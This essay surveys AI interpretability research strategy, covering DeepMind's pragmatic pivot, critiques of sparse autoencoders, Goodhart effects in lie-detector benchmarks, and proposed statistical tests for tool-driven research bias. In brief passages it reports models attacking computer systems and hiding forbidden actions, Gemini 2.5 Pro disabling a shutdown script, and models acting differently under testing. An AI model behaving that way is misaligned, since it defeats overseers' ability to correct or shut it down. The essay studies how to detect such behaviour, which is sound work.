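In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from a safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that should track progress towards the goal.

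Nanda's team turned to pragmatic interpretability partly because existing techniques struggled with long, agentic behaviour. The team also regretted how it had spent 2024, when it worked mostly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents. Nanda and colleagues now call this a significant tactical error, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls the metrics mediocre and recalls the attitude at the time as "this is a number and we can try to do better". He doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year.

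Researchers outside DeepMind have also felt pressure to report a number. Cammarata doubts that a single score for how readable a model's neurons are matters very much. But when he removed the estimated score from a draft of his essay, early reviewers felt unanchored, and the published version includes it.

Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often needed to know what the model was "thinking". Monitoring a model's written reasoning was also becoming less dependable. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey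 added that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, was proving tractable.

Of the examples here, DeepMind comes closest to admitting that a tool steered its research. For about six months, a capable team let an easily measured SAE metric guide its day-to-day work. But the team had taken up SAEs because it already hoped to decompose any activation into understandable parts, much as Hubel built his electrode to pursue questions that neuroscientists were already asking.

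According to Nanda and colleagues, researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but saw only minor signs of this before 2025. A team cannot study a behaviour that its models barely show, so it would be unfair to conclude that the laboratories had been neglecting deception and test recognition. Both announcements also come from people explaining a new strategy, who have some reason to criticise the old one, and two large company laboratories may not resemble the rest of the field.

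The DeepMind team also thinks interpretability researchers, itself included, are too fond of elaborate techniques, a bias that runs counter to the usual streetlight account. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt said that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied. The researchers stopped there, without using any tools for reading activations.

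### Casper's complaint about demonstrations

The safety researcher Stephen Casper made the complaint more sharply in May 2024, when Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper praised the experiments but thought the paper continued a habit of relying on easy demonstrations and hand-picked examples. The paper had not shown that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

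In a later exchange, Casper said it would have been more convincing to take a list of edits from an earlier study, try to make them with SAEs, and compare the results with those of other methods. Anthropic had instead demonstrated steering with latents it had already found. Choosing the edits first matters because the largest dictionary had 34 million latents. If only one in a thousand steered the model cleanly, researchers could still choose from 34,000 good demonstrations.

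Casper had published ten predictions about the paper in advance, with probabilities. He judged that it did three of the ten things, compared with the 3.74 he had expected, so it scored −0.74 on his scale. That shortfall is too small to add much to the argument. The point about choosing tasks beforehand was much stronger, and later tests supported it when SAEs often lost to simpler methods.

Defenders replied that nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model, and that finding out was valuable in itself. Outsiders could run the missing comparisons on smaller models, but only a company like Anthropic could run the experiment on its own model. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have done that experiment first, but it does not explain why the steering examples lacked a comparison with simpler methods.

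Casper also worried about how people interpret such results. A policy document from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Casper thought broad statements about interpretable features encouraged this misconception, while others blamed the firm, since Anthropic had said openly that much remained to be done. One careless document is weak evidence of reporting bias, but it shows that policymakers can hear about a successful demonstration without its caveats.

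### When it makes sense to search under the light

The drunk man in the joke may be behaving rationally. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that his keys are under the streetlight and an 80 per cent chance that they are in the park. If they are under the light, an hour's search has a 50 per cent chance of finding them. In the dark park, the chance is only 5 per cent. The first hour is then better spent under the light:

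| Hours already spent under the light | Chance of success in the next hour, under the light | Chance of success in the next hour, in the park |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 4.7% |

A man who probably lost his keys in a dark park can reasonably look under a nearby streetlight first, where searching is easier. After two fruitless hours he should go to the park, because each failed search makes it less likely that the keys are under the light. Researchers can likewise be right to start with tractable problems even if the important answers probably lie elsewhere. But they can stay with those problems too long, and reporting bias makes this more likely. If researchers publish only their successes, others don't learn how many attempts have failed.

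Studying easily measured phenomena can also be useful in unexpected ways. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another kind of language model. Research on "register tokens" similarly improved image models. In both cases, though, the benefit was a more capable model, and safety researchers need a different kind of evidence.

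Nanda and colleagues think that networks contain some prominent, legible structure and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also affect performance. In their view, the field's successes so far came from the legible structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. They are willing to keep studying the legible structure to see how much it can explain. That is a defensible choice if dangerous behaviour tends to have a few prominent causes, but a poor one if it arises from the messier rules.

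### The case for understanding the whole model

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that the field should keep trying to understand networks fully. It compares today's practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that because future AI will differ from current models, a safety method is more likely to keep working if its developers understand why it works.

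The essay argues that researchers can measure progress on such an ambitious project, contrary to the usual objection. They can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or disable everything outside the circuit they think is responsible, and check how well the model still performs. By the strictest measures of this kind, every existing technique scores zero, so researchers use weaker measures and try to move gradually to stronger ones. This can discourage rigor, because a more rigorous paper may report a result that looks no more impressive than an older one.

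Interpretability has made measurable progress. A 2022 explanation of how a small model worked out which of two people receives something involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI researchers can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this in new models trained to have few connections. These models are easier to study, and it remains to be shown how much they reveal about the models companies use.

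A sceptic commenting on the essay questioned whether full understanding is possible. The sceptic argued that answering a single question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer, and that a large model contains too much detail for that. The sceptic still wanted the research to continue, since it might produce new tools and apply to very different future systems. Another commenter argued that training a model against a practical detector may teach it to evade the detector, while a deeper understanding could help developers fix the underlying problem.

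The "pragmatic" and "ambitious" sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Nanda and colleagues do not want ambitious work to stop, but they think the next researcher to join the field would usually do more good on other work.

### How a proxy task becomes a streetlight

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Nanda and colleagues accept that the law applies to their own approach and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now.

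A benchmark could mislead researchers if its lies are easier to detect than those in real use. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90 per cent of the lies in a benchmark come with an explicit admission, but only 5 per cent of lies in real strategic deception do. Detector A, which catches every lie with an admission and no others, would catch 90 per cent of lies on the benchmark but only 5 per cent in real use. Detector B would catch 70 per cent of lies in both settings because it detects lies equally well with or without an admission. Researchers who chose by benchmark score would discard B, the more useful detector, while appearing to make progress.

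*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that proxy tasks can also crowd out understanding. It distinguishes between judging research by what it teaches about how a model works and judging it by how much it improves a chosen result. Work that uses a model's internals takes more resources than work that ignores them, but the second standard puts the two in direct competition. The essay predicts that only projects that beat the simple methods will survive, regardless of what researchers learned from the others. Its main example is the natural language autoencoder, which can invent details and cannot show which part of an activation led to a given statement.

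The incentive the essay identifies is real, but a single example cannot show that it is displacing other research. Nanda and colleagues would answer that proxy tasks can themselves test understanding. Examples include finding a hidden goal that someone else planted and predicting how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. They also allow curiosity-driven exploration, though they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test.

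A critic of DeepMind's strategy doubted that this kind of planning allows for important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most valuable insights may come from undirected work, and members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. They expect plenty of researchers to do such work out of curiosity anyway.

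Some important questions have no good proxy task. For example, future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and Nanda and colleagues consider it extremely important to detect deception in such models. But they are too unsure what the models will look like to study the problem productively, and in such situations they usually recommend waiting for better test cases.

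## Tests for whether a tool is steering research

Six tests could help show whether interpretability tools are drawing researchers towards easily measured subjects. It should be possible to say in advance what evidence would count for or against this. Researchers have carried out parts of the first three tests, which all concern what a tool detects. The other three are still proposals, at least for interpretability, and only two of them examine researchers' choices.

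| Test | Bias it can reveal | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plant features of different kinds | Detection | Yes for frequency, only partly for nonlinear features |
| Run the tool on a null baseline | Detection (false positives) | Yes, for probes and SAEs |
| Compare errors on safety-relevant and ordinary text | Detection | In part, mostly on other specialised text |
| Draw behaviours at random and publish every attempt | Topic and reporting | Proposal |
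| Estimate what all the tools missed | Detection | Proposal |
| Compare paper counts with a ranking of risks | Topic | Proposal |

### Plant features of different kinds

One test is to build artificial activations from a known list of features and count how many the tool finds. The features should matter equally to some task but vary in frequency, from one sample in ten to one in ten million, and in form, including single directions, circles and comparisons such as "these two inputs differ". The tool has a detection bias if the share it recovers falls steeply for rare or nonlinear features, and it passes for the kinds of feature on the list if the share stays level.

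*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) contains a simple version of this test. It divides 1,024 planted features equally into four groups by frequency and strength, and reports the share recovered in each group. A feature counts as recovered if its matching latent has a similarity of at least 0.7, and no latent can count for two features. Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs recover few rare features, compared each feature with its nearest latent, so one latent could count twice, and recovery rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

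The number of features active at once also affects recovery. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs generally fail to recover every planted feature unless very few are active together. The training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in a space of 128 dimensions. But each sample combined only three features, and all features were equally common, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method recovers rare ones.

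The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is more realistic. The best SAEs averaged an F1 score of about 0.88 (1 is perfect), while linear probes trained with the right answers averaged 0.97 on the most common features. The SAEs therefore missed information that was available in linear form. One design, which selects its latents one after another, explained the most variance but matched the planted features poorly, so judging the designs by reconstruction alone would have led to the wrong choice.

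However, the rarest features in the standard version of this benchmark occur in about one sample in 2,000, so an SAE's 200 million training samples contain about 100,000 examples of each. They would contain only about 20 examples of a feature that occurs once in ten million samples. Researchers can change the frequencies, and a test for blind spots in safety research should include much rarer features.

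Nonlinear features are a bigger gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave curved features to future work and say scoring SAEs on them is difficult. A circular feature has no single direction to compare with a latent, so the experimenter would have to check whether a small group of latents reveals the position on the circle. Lampinen and colleagues varied both complexity and frequency, but they measured how much variance each feature explained, not how many features a tool recovered.

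A tool can also pass this test and fail on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns", which are structures that nobody has thought to plant in a test.

### Run the tool on a null baseline

One such test compares a trained network with random versions of it, or with any altered version that lacks what the method is supposed to find. The finding passes if the trained network scores clearly better, but it is probably a false positive if the altered versions score about as well. Tests of this kind have exposed weak results from probes and SAEs.

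The test can take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 altered versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the trained network beats all of them, because the p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. But a researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 altered versions.

The choice of baseline determines what the test can show:

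| Altered version | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Training produced the structure |
| Random weights in one block of layers | That block contributes to it |
| Randomly rotated activations | The individual neurons matter, not just the space as a whole |
| Shuffled labels | The probe has learned more than chance patterns |
| A partly trained network | The structure developed later in training |

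An unsuitable baseline can make a sound result look worthless. A linear probe trained on rotated activations works as well as one trained on the original activations, because the probe's weights can rotate too. A baseline that rotates the activations would therefore match the original result even if the probe had found something real.

Researchers can test their scores in a similar way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes an SAE whose decoder directions are shuffled, so its latents are active at the right times but contribute the wrong directions. A score based only on when latents are active cannot detect this damage, so it cannot alone show that an SAE has learned the right directions.

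### Compare errors on safety-relevant and ordinary text

If an SAE misses safety-relevant computation, it should reconstruct activations less accurately while that computation is running. A researcher could compare the reconstruction error on texts in which a model deceives a user with the error on ordinary texts. A larger error on the deceptive texts would suggest detection bias. Similar errors would be evidence against this bias, especially if replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also harmed its predictions equally on both kinds of text.

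But an SAE may do badly on a text simply because the text is unfamiliar. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured the share of variance explained on several kinds of text, using one SAE for each of two models:

| Text | SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B | SAE for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
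| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

Both SAEs did much worse on chemistry than on general text, although chemistry has nothing to do with deception. Koriagin and colleagues then trained 1,024 extra latents on the errors for each specialised subject. These raised the Qwen figures to 0.716 for chemistry and 0.725 for Russian, about the same as for general text. Much of the error had come from features the SAE could learn once it had suitable examples.

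Transcripts of an agent breaking into a computer would also be unusual for an SAE trained on web pages. A fair comparison therefore needs harmless transcripts that are equally unusual, such as those from an agent's authorised security test.

The model's loss can also mislead. With the Qwen SAE in place, the loss was 0.94 on chemistry and 2.39 on general text, even though the SAE explained less of the variance on chemistry. The chemistry texts were presumably easier to predict even without the SAE. Researchers should instead compare how much the SAE raises the loss on each kind of text.

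A more direct version of the test uses a linear probe. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, and e = x − x̂ is the error, then

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A probe's weighted sum splits exactly into a part the SAE preserves and a part it loses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this split to a published deception probe for Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal, and the other 74 per cent was in the reconstruction error. Removing the latents most closely aligned with the probe reversed about a third of its classifications on reconstructed activations, but almost none on the original activations. A researcher who studied only the latents would have missed most of the signal the probe used.

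This is the most relevant result so far, but it doesn't yet show a bias against deception. If a probe for French also lost 74 per cent of its signal, the loss would only show that the SAE is poor. The test needs equally accurate probes for harmless properties that are equally rare in the SAE's training text.

Large reconstruction errors can also serve as a warning. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs only on safe text, and one of their methods flags inputs with large reconstruction errors. Across six models, it separated unsafe from safe inputs with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.92, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on labelled examples. The SAEs had not seen unsafe inputs in training, so an SAE trained on a wider range of text might not have larger errors on them.

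A small reconstruction error doesn't fully rule out a problem with an SAE either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct unusual inputs, even ones far outside the training data, well enough that the inputs go unnoticed.

If a gap remains, it may help to split the SAE's error into the part that a linear function of the activation can predict and the part that it can't. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that, on clinical text, general SAEs left more linearly predictable error than SAEs trained on clinical text. A large linear part therefore suggests that training on more suitable text would help. If safety-relevant texts still had a larger error after such training, the SAE's design would be a more likely cause.

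### Draw behaviours before choosing a tool

A researcher who starts with a tool can usually find some behaviour that suits it. To avoid this, a team could collect reports of AI incidents, describe the behaviour in each one without mentioning any tool, and pick some at random to study. The team would then decide what counts as a success, choose its tools, and publish every attempt. An attempt could reasonably count as a success if someone using the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts better than someone who has only read the transcripts.

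Karvonen and colleagues came close to this when they tested three tools on odd behaviours that nobody had planted and found that none of them helped, but they did not draw the behaviours from incident reports. Smith and colleagues set a good precedent for publishing failures when they reported in a forum post that SAEs had done worse than linear probes. They said they had not considered the work a good fit for a paper, so anyone who counted only papers would have missed that failure.

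Suppose the team draws 30 behaviours and explains none of them. If the tool's true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After 30 failures and no successes, the tool's success rate is probably below about 10 per cent. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. The team would need about 300 failures to lower the limit to 1 per cent. The tool may still work occasionally, since one with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail 30 times in a row about 21 per cent of the time.

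The rule assumes the attempts are independent. If the 30 incidents came from only six underlying causes, and the tool either handled a cause or did not, the team would effectively have six attempts, and the upper limit would be about 39 per cent.

The team could test for topic bias by comparing the tool's success rate on randomly drawn behaviours with its rate on behaviours that researchers chose themselves. For example, if a tool explained 24 of 30 chosen behaviours but only 6 of 30 drawn at random, the difference would suggest that researchers pick behaviours that suit the tool. Similar success rates would count against topic bias.

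Publishing every attempt makes it possible to measure reporting bias too. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a tool succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts, and that researchers publish 90 per cent of their successes but only 10 per cent of their failures. The published success rate would be

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69 per cent

A complete record would show the true rate. If the published rate were close to it, there would be little sign of reporting bias. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology adopted pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they see the results, and registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before its results exist. Both would make it harder for interpretability researchers to leave failures unreported.

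Incident reports are also biased, because they include only what somebody noticed, so a successful deception may never appear in one. Some reported incidents involve models that outside researchers cannot run, as METR found after the attack on Hugging Face. The team should list those cases separately, since they provide no evidence about whether the tool would have worked.

### Estimate what every tool missed

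Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), people have also used this method, called capture and recapture, to estimate how many faults a large piece of software contains. It could in principle estimate how many features a set of interpretability tools has missed.

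Suppose one tool finds 60 features, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. These numbers are made up. The second tool found 40 of the first tool's 60 features, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all features, its 50 must be two thirds of the total:

N = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together, the tools have found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different features, so about 5 of the estimated 75 remain unseen. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* describes an adjusted version of the formula with a confidence interval. It also gives about 75 here, with an interval of roughly 69 to 81. Since 70 have already been found, that interval leaves between 0 and 11 unseen.

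A large number of unseen features would suggest that the tools share a detection problem. A small number would count in the tools' favour, but only if they rely on different assumptions. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method: the sources are independent, items on the two lists can be matched correctly, every item is equally likely to be found, and the population does not change. A trained model with fixed weights meets the last condition, but the first three are doubtful.

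It is harder to decide whether two features are the same than whether two people are. If the researchers used a stricter definition of "the same feature" and recognised 30 matches instead of 40, the estimated total would rise from 75 to 100. An SAE may also use several latents for what another tool counts as one feature, such as the circle that represents the weekdays.

Unequal chances of detection are more serious, because they can make the tools look far better than they are. Imagine a model with 100 features, half easy and half hard. Each of two tools independently finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. On average:

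- each tool finds 45 + 5 = 50 features;
- both tools find 40.5 + 0.5 = 41 of the same features;
- the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61.

The tools have found 59 different features between them, so the formula suggests that about two remain unseen. The true number is 41.

Features that neither tool can detect have no effect on the estimate. If the first example's model also contained 100 such features, the two lists would stay the same and the formula would still give 5 unseen features instead of 105.

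Interpretability tools may well share blind spots of this kind. Linear probes and SAEs both look for directions, and several SAE designs rely on flat boundaries. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. More data may not solve the problem. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) explains that when some items are harder to detect than others, no amount of data can rule out a large number of unseen ones.

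It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a lower-bound formula because milder cases of whooping cough are less likely to be tested and reported.

Tools can also overlap too little. If one specialised in curved features and another in single directions, they would share few discoveries and the estimated total would be too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because it takes a third to check whether the first two are independent. Suppose a third tool finds 40 features, and each of the first two also found 30 of those. If the first two worked independently, they should share about 30 × 30 / 40 = 22.5 of the 40. If they share 29, they tend to find the same features.

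The third tool should differ from the others as much as possible, as the glass pipette differed from the metal electrode by detecting cells that did not fire. It might analyse the model's weights. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features against proposed validity criteria, says that no comparisons between SAE features, probes and weights exist. This is slightly too strong, since Saurez and colleagues found some agreement between SAE latents and directions obtained another way. But the test needs lists of features from several tools, with agreed rules for matching them. Researchers could first try the method on planted features, where they can check the estimate against the true total.

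### Compare paper counts with a ranking of risks

The most direct test of topic bias is to see whether researchers study the behaviours that matter most. People who do not depend on the tools, such as incident investigators, would rank behaviours by how much harm they could cause. Other people would then count interpretability papers by behaviour and by tool, without seeing the ranking. Stoeger and colleagues made a similar comparison for human genes.

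If the counts followed the ranking, there would be little sign of topic bias. A mismatch would justify looking further, but it would not show that the tools caused it. Researchers may avoid a behaviour because it is rare in current models, or because nobody knows how to study it by any method.

Safety papers that do not use these tools provide a useful comparison. Suppose that after a new tool became popular, the share of interpretability papers about hidden goals fell from 20 to 10 per cent, while the share of other safety papers about them rose from 20 to 25 per cent. This pattern would be much better evidence of steering than a low count alone. If both shares had fallen equally, the cause would more likely lie outside interpretability.

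Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort. One paper may take a weekend and another two years, and companies do not publish all their work. A topic may need few papers because researchers have already solved the main problem. The ranking could be wrong too, especially if the people who make it know only about the dangers that existing tools have revealed.

### Proposed standards

Researchers have also proposed standards for individual findings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. For the third step, it discusses benchmarks and "model organisms", models that serve as convenient test cases.

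Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a translation model with a neuron that affects whether the Spanish word for "doctor" is masculine. If every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, nobody can tell from that data whether the neuron responds to the profession or to the person's sex. Only a response to the profession would suggest that the model is biased. Sentences about men who aren't doctors would distinguish the two explanations, so the claim needs testing on new data.

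Another safeguard is to state exactly what a method measures. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists, for each of five families of methods, what researchers use it to claim and what it actually estimates. A linear probe, for example, shows only that a flat boundary separates examples with a concept from those without it.

*Case Study* applies more than twenty criteria to SAE features and rates the evidence as weak in all five of its categories, though it accepts that many of the features may be real. It notes that the texts that activate a latent most strongly are circular evidence for its label, because the label came from those texts. For a "deception" latent, it calls for checking whether the latent stays inactive on sarcasm and fiction. This is reasonable, since a monitor that reacted to all fiction about deception would be of little use. However, the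 ratings are matters of judgement, and another assessor might rate the evidence for the best-studied latents more highly.

Benchmarks with known answers can show whether researchers' usual scores lead them to the right explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) does this for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think carry out a particular task. It measures how often a common score, faithfulness, favours the worse of two candidate circuits and how much worse that circuit is. It measures both because frequent mistakes between nearly equal candidates may matter less than a few large ones.

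These standards would make individual findings more trustworthy, but they apply only after someone has chosen what to study. Researchers could follow them all and still spend most of their time on unimportant behaviours.

### What a small team could do first

Planted features are the best place to start, because the right answers are known and the tests need little compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training one SAE on their benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. A team could train five designs five times each in about six to eight hours. Much rarer features would be the most useful addition to the benchmark, and curved features would be the next most useful.

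The team could then add null baselines on a real model. Shuffling a probe's labels requires only retraining the probe. Training the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues takes longer, about 12 hours each on one A100, an older chip. Training all three random versions and a full SAE would take about two days.

A small team could also try the random draw with ten incidents it can reproduce on a model with public weights. If the tool failed on all ten, its success rate would be below about 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is loose, but it would be enough to challenge an impression that the tool usually works. The team should publish its list of behaviours and its criterion for success before it starts.

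Capture-recapture can wait until there are at least three sufficiently different tools and a reliable way to match their findings. Ranking the risks requires no computing and could start immediately, since it has to be finished before anyone counts the papers.
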